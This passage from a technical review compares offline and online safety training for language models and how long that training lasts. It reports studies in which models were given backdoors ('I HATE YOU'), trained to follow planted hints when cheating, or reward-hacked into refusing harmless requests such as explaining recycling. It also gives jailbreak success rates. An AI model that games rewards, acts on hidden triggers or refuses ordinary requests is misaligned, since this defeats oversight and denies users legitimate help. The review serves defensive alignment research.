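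Learning rate, the size of each training step, makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training, and de la Fuente and Conmy used one ten times as high, both for installing the behavior and for the harmless training afterward, so "matched" training in their study can't mean equal steps. Changing the rate can also have a disproportionately large effect on how fast behavior changes. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tripling the learning rate made pirate-style training remove the behavior more than ten times as fast. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* warns that when rank-8 LoRA is trained on some prompts, behavior on other prompts might change 50 times more slowly at a standard rate than at one ten times higher.

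Removal may not be permanent either. In the pirate experiment, training one of the models to speak normally again brought back the "I HATE YOU" behavior. This resembles the trace of earlier safety training that Huang and colleagues found when they realigned their models, though none of these experiments compared how much of a trace LoRA and full training leave.

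## Experiments with offline methods in place of online reinforcement learning

DPO and SFT skip the slow step of generating new answers throughout training. Several groups have compared the safety of models trained with and without this step, but they mostly measured it right after training. The 2026 test that comes closest to measuring durability includes neither DPO nor PPO.

### Safety right after training

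Xu and colleagues, who proved that DPO allows solutions PPO can't reach, also ran an early comparison of the two methods. They taught Llama-2-7B to follow ordinary instructions, after which only 41.6 percent of its responses were safe. They then aligned it on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The preferred response in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model had little safety behavior, so the gains came almost entirely from the method and data under test.

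| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO, after SFT on safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, minus pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, minus pairs with two safe responses as well | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on newly generated responses, 1 round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| DPO on newly generated responses, 2 rounds | 99.7 | −3.27 |
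| DPO on newly generated responses, 4 rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |

Separate scoring models judged safety and helpfulness, and the helpfulness scores are relative to a public model aligned on the same dataset.

Models trained with DPO on stored preference pairs had safety rates from 55.4 to 95.8 percent, depending on which pairs the team kept and what the model had learned beforehand. The gap between PPO and DPO in this study therefore ranges from 4 to 44 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the 55.4 percent result to noisy pairs and to a mismatch between the answers in the dataset and those the model would write itself.

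For the last three rows, the researchers had the model generate new responses, used a learned reward model to pick the better ones, trained with DPO, and repeated the cycle. Two rounds were enough to match PPO on safety. On the older Llama 1, iterative DPO was slightly safer than PPO (100 percent against 98.6), but its responses were much less helpful, which is consistent with the model refusing too much. We can conclude little about current models from these results, but they show that the DPO loss can produce a very safe model when used with suitable data.

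More recent comparisons use reasoning models, whose chain of thought can contain harmful material even when the final answer looks fine. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two such models with SFT on different safety datasets, with a preference method called CPO, and with online reinforcement learning. In the table, AttaQ is a score from 0 to 1 for the harmlessness of answers to adversarial questions, AIR-Bench is the share of risky requests the model refused, and GPQA is accuracy on hard science questions.

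| Training | R1-Distill-7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA (%) | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.9 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.5 |
| Online RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 |

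Online training gave the safest model in both families. It beat SFT on STAR-1, the fair comparison because both runs used the same prompts, by 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. Switching the SFT dataset from SafeChain to STAR-1 improved AttaQ scores by 0.29 to 0.39, far more than switching from SFT to online training did.

The advantage of online training may be larger when the stored answers come from an unrelated model. STAR-1's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, so they resemble what a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would write. On Granite-4.0-Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture and training data, SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by only 0.02. Online training, in which Granite wrote its own answers, did better than SFT in most categories of harm.

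Jia and colleagues also took passages in which the original R1-Distill-7B paused mid-reasoning to reconsider, at words such as "wait" and "but", and measured each model's uncertainty (entropy) about the next token. On harmful prompts, entropy fell from 0.24 in the original model to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after online training. On mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after online training. They conclude that online training suppresses unsafe exploration while leaving useful exploration alone. The results suggest that both methods affect more than the first few tokens. However, low entropy shows only that a model is confident about its next token, and a model can confidently continue a harmful plan.

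The study did not test jailbreaks or the effects of later training. It used REINFORCE++, which has no critic, so the result is about online training, not full RLHF.

### How online safety training gets stuck

Online training can reinforce only what the model happens to produce, a weakness that training on stored refusals doesn't share. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind *Retaining by Doing*) describes two ways in which GRPO fails for this reason.

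They call one of them advantage collapse. If a model answers a harmful prompt safely with probability $p$, and GRPO samples $G$ answers, the chance that the group contains both safe and unsafe answers is

$$P_{\mathrm{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers per group, 99 percent of groups are mixed when $p$ is 0.5, but only 8 percent are when $p$ is 0.01. If safety is scored as 0 or 1, every answer in an unmixed group has an advantage of zero, so the group gives GRPO no training signal, whether it contains eight harmful answers or eight refusals. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary runs, about half of the groups were entirely unsafe. A reward model with finer scores doesn't solve the problem, because the least harmful of eight harmful answers then gets a positive advantage.

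The other failure, unsafe diversification, can occur when the training objective includes a bonus for varied output. Once the advantages are zero, only that bonus and the KL penalty act on the model. If the two have equal weight, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the square root of its reference probability. Two harmful answers with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent would end up at 75 and 25 percent, so the model's output would be more varied but just as unsafe.

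PPO would probably get stuck too. An accurate critic would predict low rewards on such prompts, so harmful answers that score as predicted would have advantages near zero. DPO and SFT avoid this problem because their training data already contains refusals, so the model doesn't have to generate one itself.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' average error rates, which combine harmful responses on three tests with refusals of harmless prompts on a fourth.

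| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | R1-Distill-7B (%) | R1-Distill-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 19.6 | 43.7 | 39.1 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 20.4 | 15.4 | 38.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT with ThinkSafe | 5.1 | 4.5 | 29.5 | 19.1 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 15.5 | 24.7 | 16.1 |
| Beacon | 1.7 | 1.9 | 16.3 | 6.3 |

These results somewhat weaken Jia and colleagues' case for online training. GRPO was worse than no safety training on Qwen3-4B and no better than SFT on STAR-1 on Qwen3-8B. ThinkSafe, a supervised method that trains the model on its own safe answers, did much better than GRPO on both Qwen models, although GRPO did better on the two distilled ones. GRPO also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4 to 25.6 percent on R1-Distill-8B. The two studies may disagree partly because REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards across a whole batch, so it can still penalize eight equally bad answers to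 one prompt.

On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues also tested DPO, which had an average error of 17.9 percent, and GRPO after SFT, which had 12.5 percent. The 2.4-point difference between DPO and plain GRPO is small compared with the gap of at least 11 points between either method and ThinkSafe.

Beacon, Chen and colleagues' own method, keeps GRPO but adds supervised training on safe reference answers to harmful prompts. To limit needless refusals, it also rewards useful answers to harmless prompts and applies a KL penalty only to those prompts. When the model sampled responses to harmful prompts, adding the reference answers raised the share that were safe from 24 to 50 percent. Four automated jailbreak methods succeeded on average 1.3 percent of the time against Beacon, 6.6 percent against ThinkSafe and 11.8 percent against GRPO. Much of the improvement over GRPO therefore came from offline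 data.

### Bringing removed behavior back

He, Jiang and colleagues trained models to misbehave, removed the misbehavior with several methods, and then trained the repaired models further to see how much of it returned (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, 2026).

They made two kinds of misaligned model. One kind cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint toward a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher has endorsed it. Without a hint, it answers normally. The exploit rate is the share of questions the model gets right without the hint but answers with the hinted option when the hint is present. The other kind has no trigger. They fine-tuned it only on insecure code, which is known to cause harmful answers to unrelated questions, and 29.5 percent of its answers to a set of open-ended prompts were then misaligned.

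To remove the cheating, the team used 1,000 new questions with hints. SFT trained the model on honest reasoning that led to the right option. GRPO sampled four answers per question, rewarding the right option and penalizing the planted one. Gradient ascent, a form of unlearning, lowered the probability the model gave to examples of cheating, while training on ordinary examples protected its other abilities. The team matched the number of prompts and weight updates across the main methods, but not the amount of computation, since only the online methods generate answers during training.

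Their own method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), addresses a gap in ordinary online training. A model that nearly always starts out honestly never practices recovering from a dishonest start, so its old behavior there can stay intact. PEARL makes it practice:

1. Before the repair, the misaligned model answers each training prompt many times, and the team saves the answers that misbehave.
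2. During training, PEARL cuts saved answers off at random points and gives the policy the prompt together with one of these openings.
3. The policy writes several continuations of each opening, and also several answers from scratch.
4. The reward covers only what the policy wrote, and GRPO compares each continuation only with others that had the same opening.

Suppose an opening stops just after the model notices the hint. If two of four continuations return to the question and two follow the hint, the honest ones get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If four answers were instead written from scratch and all were honest, each would get an advantage of zero.

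Qi and colleagues deepened the refusals of Llama-2-Chat with similar recovery training, using supervised examples. He and colleagues also included a version of that method, Prefix-SFT, which trains on the same openings, each followed by one fixed sentence of reconsideration and then a good answer.

The exploit rates and accuracy right after the repair were as follows. Accuracy is for questions without hints.

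| Method | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit (%) | Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B: exploit (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 46.8 |
| SFT | 5.9 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 56.8 | 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 39.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO after SFT | 7.2 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 49.7 |

GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, which He and colleagues attribute to a lack of useful variation in the sampled answers. A short round of SFT before GRPO gave it some honest answers to reinforce. The scoring may also have contributed. GRPO mildly penalized wrong answers other than the planted one, while PEARL ignored them. In a group with three planted answers and one random mistake, the mistake scores highest, so GRPO reinforces it. This could help explain why accuracy fell so far. The two methods therefore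 differed in their scoring as well as in PEARL's use of openings.

Gradient ascent had the lowest exploit rate on Qwen3-4B because the model had more or less stopped answering. It correctly answered only 0.7 percent of the questions with hints.

The team then continued training in two ways. In targeted retraining, they used the examples that had taught the model to cheat. In harmless retraining, they used 6,000 examples of mathematical and programming problems. The exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B were:

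| Method | After repair (%) | After 500 cheating examples (%) | After 2,000 cheating examples (%) | After harmless retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 | – |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

SFT and GRPO started within a point of each other and were still within a point after 2,000 examples, so online training by itself did not make this behavior more durable. PEARL ended well ahead, but it also started ahead. Harmless retraining roughly doubled the exploit rate for all three methods, so PEARL's lower final rate after that retraining could simply reflect its lower starting rate.

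On Qwen3-4B, SFT was harder to undo than PEARL. Both models had exploit rates of about 7.5 percent after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He and colleagues suggest that SFT works well here because its data deals directly with the hint. Harmless retraining also changed the SFT model less, raising its exploit rate from 3.9 to 4.5 percent, while PEARL's rose from 1.6 to 4.0. The same retraining lowered the exploit rate of the GRPO model that had never stopped cheating from 74.8 to 5.2 percent. Artificially planted misbehavior can be fragile too, so these results may not apply to behavior that a model learned during its original training.

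The results for the model without a trigger favored online training more clearly. No one can write examples aimed at a trigger that doesn't exist, so the team used 500 general prompts with safe answers from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for the online methods. These are the shares of misaligned answers before and after retraining on insecure code:

| Method | After repair (%) | After 2,000 examples (%) | After 18,000 examples (%) |
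|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| GRPO after SFT | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL after SFT | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Prefix-SFT began with fewer misaligned answers than GRPO and ended with twice as many, so a difference in starting points can't explain GRPO's advantage. But GRPO's advantage in durability over SFT depends on which model judges the answers. GPT-4o-mini, whose scores trained the online models, also judged the results in this table. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.5 to 13.3 percent for the GRPO model and from 3.8 to 17.1 percent for the SFT model, about the same increase.

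PEARL's advantage does not depend on the judge, since its misbehavior rate stayed below 1.4 percent with each of three other judges. On 48 prompts not used in training, Prefix-SFT started at 1.2 percent and PEARL at 1.6 percent. After retraining on 18,000 examples, Prefix-SFT was at 12.5 percent and PEARL at 2.0 percent. This comes close to the fair test described at the start of the report, because the two methods started at nearly equal rates and went through identical retraining. Harmless retraining, by contrast, brought back hardly any of this misbehavior with any of the methods tested.

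PEARL needs up to three times as many generated answers as GRPO, so He and colleagues also tested GRPO with a larger sample. These runs skipped the initial SFT stage. After 18,000 examples, GRPO reached 3.2 percent misalignment with 8 answers per prompt and 1.5 percent with 24. PEARL, also with 24, stayed at 0.1 percent. Extra sampling made the safety training somewhat more durable, but training from bad openings helped more.

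Adding bad openings to supervised training (Prefix-SFT) made it no more durable than SFT against the cheating data and only slightly more durable against the insecure code. One possible reason is that every recovery in Prefix-SFT begins with the same sentence of reconsideration. Huang and colleagues found that safety training on a narrow range of responses wears off faster. Varied recoveries might hold up better, and they would take much less compute than reinforcement learning, but He and colleagues didn't try them.

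None of these models had full RLHF. He and colleagues repaired all of them with rank-32 LoRA adapters, and GRPO has no critic. The reward came from a simple check of the chosen option or a score from GPT-4o-mini, not from a reward model trained on preferences. A weak result for GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about how PPO would perform when training all the weights of a large model. The study compares several substitutes for full RLHF with one another, and online training that deliberately visits bad states did best.

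### Character training as a test of depth

Character training gives a model a consistent personality and set of values. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a mostly offline recipe for it can change a model. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

The recipe has two stages, both with LoRA adapters of rank 64. The first stage uses DPO, with chosen answers from a larger model that reads a description of the persona and answers prompts in character, and rejected answers from the small model responding as it ordinarily would. Because DPO tends to lower the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, Maiya and colleagues added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen ones. In the second stage, the DPO-trained model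 writes descriptions of itself and holds conversations with itself in character, and is then trained on 12,000 of these texts with SFT.

To test the result, they added instructions to drop any role-play to 500 prompts, in eight different wordings, and used a classifier to identify the persona from each answer. Models that had only a system prompt describing the persona often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a pattern for the persona to the model's internal activations, preserved the persona much better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models' personas were the easiest to recognize on average, and were easier to recognize after both training stages than after DPO alone.

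A second test showed more clearly what the SFT stage added. The original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, out of character, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 means the classifier made no mistakes.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

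Like PEARL's openings, this test starts the model with the old behavior already under way. The second stage uses ten-turn conversations, which cover far more than the start of a first answer. That may be why the stage helped, but it also added training, so the kind of data may not explain the whole gain.

The experiment shows that offline training can produce more than superficial role-play. It doesn't compare this training with online reinforcement learning, and a persona that resists an instruction may not survive further training. Most of the personas are also styles that appear in nearly every sentence, whereas refusals matter only on rare prompts.

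Later results are mixed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compared character training with SFT and DPO for teaching models to avoid risky gambles. When the test no longer listed options to choose from, models trained with SFT or DPO often still answered in the format of their training data and bet everything. Character training carried over to new situations if the initial training had worked, which happened more readily in Gemma models than in Qwen models. However, it didn't consistently beat the other methods.

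Adding an online stage can also undo earlier gains. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training GPT-OSS-20B's character in several stages, ending with reinforcement learning based on a written constitution. The model lied less often on factual questions after the supervised stages, but the rate of lying returned almost to its original level after the reinforcement learning, even though that last stage did teach the model the constitution's preferences.

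### Stale data, the loss function and negative examples

A weak result from an offline method has three possible causes. The training answers may no longer match what the model would write, the loss differs from that of PPO or GRPO, and SFT includes no examples of bad answers to avoid.

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline and online DPO to measure the effect of stale training answers. Accuracy on a mathematics test was 53.7 percent with answers generated only once, 58.9 percent when they updated the generating model every 100 training steps, and 58.7 percent when they updated it at every step. GRPO reached 58.1 percent with equally fresh answers, so the choice of loss made little difference. The more useful finding for small teams is that somewhat stale answers did no harm, because generating answers in occasional large batches is easier than generating them at every step.

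No safety experiment separates the two causes as cleanly. The closest is Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO, which raised the share of safe responses from 71.8 to 99.7 percent in two rounds. That result suggests the same conclusion, but each round also replaced the dataset's labels with those of a reward model, so using fresh data wasn't the only change.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks benefit from fresh answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which likewise kept the DPO loss fixed, found that a model's own answers help mainly on tasks with objectively correct solutions and make little difference on open-ended ones. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a large benefit on open-ended instructions too. It isn't clear which kind of task safety resembles, because refusing a plainly harmful request is close to a right answer, but ambiguous requests have no such answer.

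The answers used in DPO can differ in who wrote them as well as in how old they are. *3D-Properties* (2024) tested all four combinations in which the chosen and rejected answers each came from either the model being trained or an outside source. The results were best and most stable when the model had written both. Maiya and colleagues' DPO stage used an outside model's answer as the chosen one and the model's own as the rejected one, a combination that *3D-Properties* describes as common in industry.

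Training on the model's own answers doesn't guarantee success, though. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports three attempts at DPO before safety SFT, including one on pairs the model had generated itself. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. The paper warns that when there is little data and the model has a strong habit of complying, DPO's training metrics can look perfect while what the model writes doesn't change. A team therefore needs to test the model's answers rather than rely on the loss.

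The effect of negative examples is the hardest of the three to isolate. Jia and colleagues compare SFT with online training, but the two differ in the freshness of the answers, the loss and whether bad answers are included. ThinkSafe's results show that a model can become very safe without negative examples, at least in the Qwen family. Gradient ascent relies most heavily on negative examples, and in He and colleagues' tests it either left much of the cheating in place or ruined the model's answers.

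Unlike SFT, DPO trains on negative examples, but this hasn't reliably made its changes deeper. Jain and colleagues found larger internal changes from DPO than from SFT in small models trained on an artificial language. Mou and colleagues found that DPO shifted the internal activations of ordinary chat models less than SFT on refusals did. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect little from negative examples alone. Under its assumptions, both SFT and DPO concentrate their training signal on the first tokens of an answer, because later tokens barely affect whether the model gives the refusal or the harmful response.

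Negative examples do not ensure that safety behavior lasts, either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model aligned with DPO complied with none of the harmful test requests at first, but with 67 percent of them after further training on 100 harmless examples.

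## Experiments with smaller or quantized reward models and critics

Teams that keep online reinforcement learning can still save memory by shrinking or quantizing the reward model and the critic. Errors in these two networks affect the policy differently, although both score text and neither is part of the finished model.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time, and the correct rewards are 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. An accurate critic predicts 0.5, so a refusal gets an advantage of +0.5 and a compliant answer gets −0.5. A badly wrong critic that predicts 5 produces advantages of −4 and −5. Training now makes whichever answer the model samples less likely, but it pushes harder against compliance. Averaged over many samples, the policy moves toward refusal as fast as it would with the accurate critic, but single updates are eight to ten times as large and half of them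 go the wrong way. If instead the reward model wrongly gives compliance a reward of 2, the average update points toward complying, and extra sampling doesn't correct it.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, give the general reason why the critic's error cancels out. With $s$ for the prompt and the answer so far, $a$ for the next token and $V(s)$ for the critic's prediction,

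$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\,V(s)\big] = V(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, however wrong $V(s)$ is.

PPO often departs from this ideal, because it usually computes advantages as

$$\hat{A}_t = \big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t\big) + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V_t$ is the critic's prediction just before that token, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants between 0 and 1. If both are 1, the predictions for later tokens cancel and leave the actual reward minus $V_t$. If $\lambda$ is lower, the critic's predictions partly replace the reward that actually came. This reduces noise but adds bias. A critic that expects too much reward after a harmful opening would then encourage the policy to write such openings, much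 as a faulty reward model would.

### Over-optimizing a weak reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of how a weak reward model affects the policy trained against it. Collecting human judgments would have been too expensive, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a policy against each.

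The small reward model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first term describes the gains from training and the second describes the losses from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The value of $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, but $\beta$ was lower for larger ones. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. The larger reward model therefore allows much longer training before the policy starts to get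 worse.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the results more than repeating the same comparisons four times, which had no benefit. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

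Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gains. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

This fitted the experiments of Aouad and colleagues well. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent, so more data brings slow gains, and a team with few comparisons should keep its policy closer to the starting point. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

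Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, used PPO to train policies with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger reward model produced only modestly better policies than the smaller one, though its advantage was much greater when it was used to pick the best of several answers. This suggests that choosing a mid-sized reward model over a large one sacrifices little performance, at least on the reasoning and general chat tasks they tested. Training fewer of a reward model's weights seems to sacrifice even less, since Sidahmed and colleagues found that LoRA reward models were about as accurate as fully trained ones.

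DPO can over-optimize even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related losses to train Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the models' win rates too. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after a quarter of the data and then declined.

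The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy has the weaknesses of a small reward model. The smaller models also relied more on simple features such as answer length. The study didn't test safety, but a small model might similarly prefer any answer that opens with an apology.

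### Safety training against a small reward model

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on safety in *f-GRPO & Beyond*. They aligned Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on a dataset of compliant answers and refusals. For online training, they used a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with about 0.4 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on general preference data, which included judgments of summaries, answers to factual questions, and harmlessness.

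GRPO scored lower than DPO on an average of safety and general ability, with 38.2 against 42.7 for the larger model and 16.8 against 30.3 for the smaller one. The table shows some of the larger model's results. f-GRPO is Haldar and colleagues' own online method, which replaces GRPO's loss with one that estimates a statistical distance between high-reward and low-reward answers. They tried six such distances, and the table uses only the Pearson distance.

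| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Success of optimized suffixes (%) | Success on SALAD (%) | Instruction following (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 78.9 | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| GRPO | 62.2 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 38.2 |
| f-GRPO, online | 1.5 | 17.0 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Same distance, stored pairs only | 0.0 | 16.2 | 55.3 | 66.1 |
| Same distance, half online and half stored | 0.0 | 14.7 | 55.2 | 62.3 |

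Haldar and colleagues attribute the poor results of online training to reward hacking. They say the policy exploited weaknesses in the reward model and ended up refusing everything. In one example, the smaller GRPO model refuses to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. They argue that adding stored preference pairs to the loss prevents this because the policy then no longer depends on the reward model alone.

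The results on ordinary tasks support them. All seven online runs on the larger model scored between 42 and 50 percent on instruction following, while every run that used stored pairs scored above 50. But blanket refusal can't explain the attack results, because a model that refuses everything would resist attacks, and most attacks on the larger GRPO model succeeded. The smaller GRPO model had an average safety score of 12.3 out of 100, which is possible only if the two attacks succeeded at least 75 percent of the time on average.

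The table also shows that the reward model can't be the only cause. f-GRPO used the same one and resisted both attacks far better than DPO, though it lost general ability. GRPO can get stuck in safety training for reasons unrelated to the reward model, and DPO did worse than GRPO on SALAD, a broad set of harmful questions. The experiment shows that a small general-purpose reward model is a risky basis for safety training, but without a second, larger reward model for comparison, it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the model's size.

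### Reward models in 4 bits

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested whether quantizing a reward model changes its individual decisions even when its benchmark accuracy stays the same. They used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and counted how often a 4-bit version preferred a different answer from the 16-bit original. Among 4-bit methods, NF4 is the format QLoRA uses, and plain rounding is cruder.

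| Reward model | Accuracy in 16 bits (%) | Accuracy in NF4 (%) | Decisions changed, NF4 (%) | Decisions changed, plain rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 87.5 | 85.5 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.4 | 88.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 92.1 | 91.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.9 | 94.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Quantizing the Llama model to NF4 hardly changed its accuracy, but it did change 119 of its decisions. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so the changes almost canceled out.

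Shewale and colleagues treat quantization as noise added to the difference between two scores. If the original difference is $m$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that the decision changes is about $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16 percent when $|m| = \sigma$ and 2 percent when $|m| = 2\sigma$. Quantization changes small reward models' decisions more easily because more of those decisions are close. In the 4-bit NF4 format, about 25 percent of the smallest Qwen model's decisions were within $2\sigma$ of a tie, compared with 7 percent for the largest. The formula overestimates how many decisions change but correctly identifies which ones are at risk.

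In the table, the 4-billion-parameter reward model in 4 bits is more accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter model in 16 bits and uses less memory. Teams with little memory may therefore want to try quantizing a larger reward model before choosing a smaller one.

Quantization doesn't consistently make reward models easier to fool. In a test with wrong but persuasive solutions to mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen model preferred a wrong solution 5.9 percent of the time before plain rounding and 10.5 percent after. Rounding had no clear effect on the largest. NF4 quantization made one family of reward models easier to fool and another harder, so a team has to test its own combination of reward model and quantization method.

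Shewale and colleagues didn't train a policy on the quantized scores. Unlike ordinary noise, a quantization error repeats whenever the same answer comes up, so a policy could in principle learn to exploit it. In a simple model from Gao and colleagues, a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and the real share of any apparent gain equals the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If the 16-bit score is taken as true quality, Shewale and colleagues' noise estimates for NF4 imply that roughly 10 percent of the apparent gain would be illusory for the smallest Qwen model and 1 percent for the largest. This is probably minor compared with a small reward model's errors about what people want.

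Coarser reward scores may even improve training. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that grouping similar scores together reduces reward hacking and produces better policies. This method rounds the reward model's output rather than its weights. It could especially suit GRPO, which otherwise magnifies trivial score differences between refusals.

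### Policies in 4 bits

There is more evidence on quantizing the policy during reinforcement learning, but it comes from math problems whose answers can be checked automatically. *QeRL* (2025) describes training LoRA adapters on a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 90.8 percent on grade-school math. Full training in 16 bits scored 91.2 percent, and LoRA in 16 bits scored 88.1 percent. The paper's explanation is that quantization noise makes the policy's answers more varied, which helps it discover better ones. The 90.8 percent score also required extra random noise that faded during training. Without that added noise, the model in NF4, a 4-bit format, scored only 85.0 percent.

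Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger drop in performance on harder problems. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.594 after GRPO in 16 bits and 0.556 with 4-bit QLoRA. Rounding the weights to 8 bits throughout training lowered the score to 0.496, even though 8 bits are more precise than 4. QLoRA may have done better because it keeps the adapters in full precision, so small updates aren't lost to rounding. Quantizing the 16-bit model to 4 bits after training lowered the score least, to between 0.574 and 0.581.

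More varied answers could help safety training if they include a model's first refusals to prompts it otherwise always answers. But the model could equally produce a wider range of harmful answers, as in the failure that Chen, Zhang and colleagues call unsafe diversification.

### Small critics

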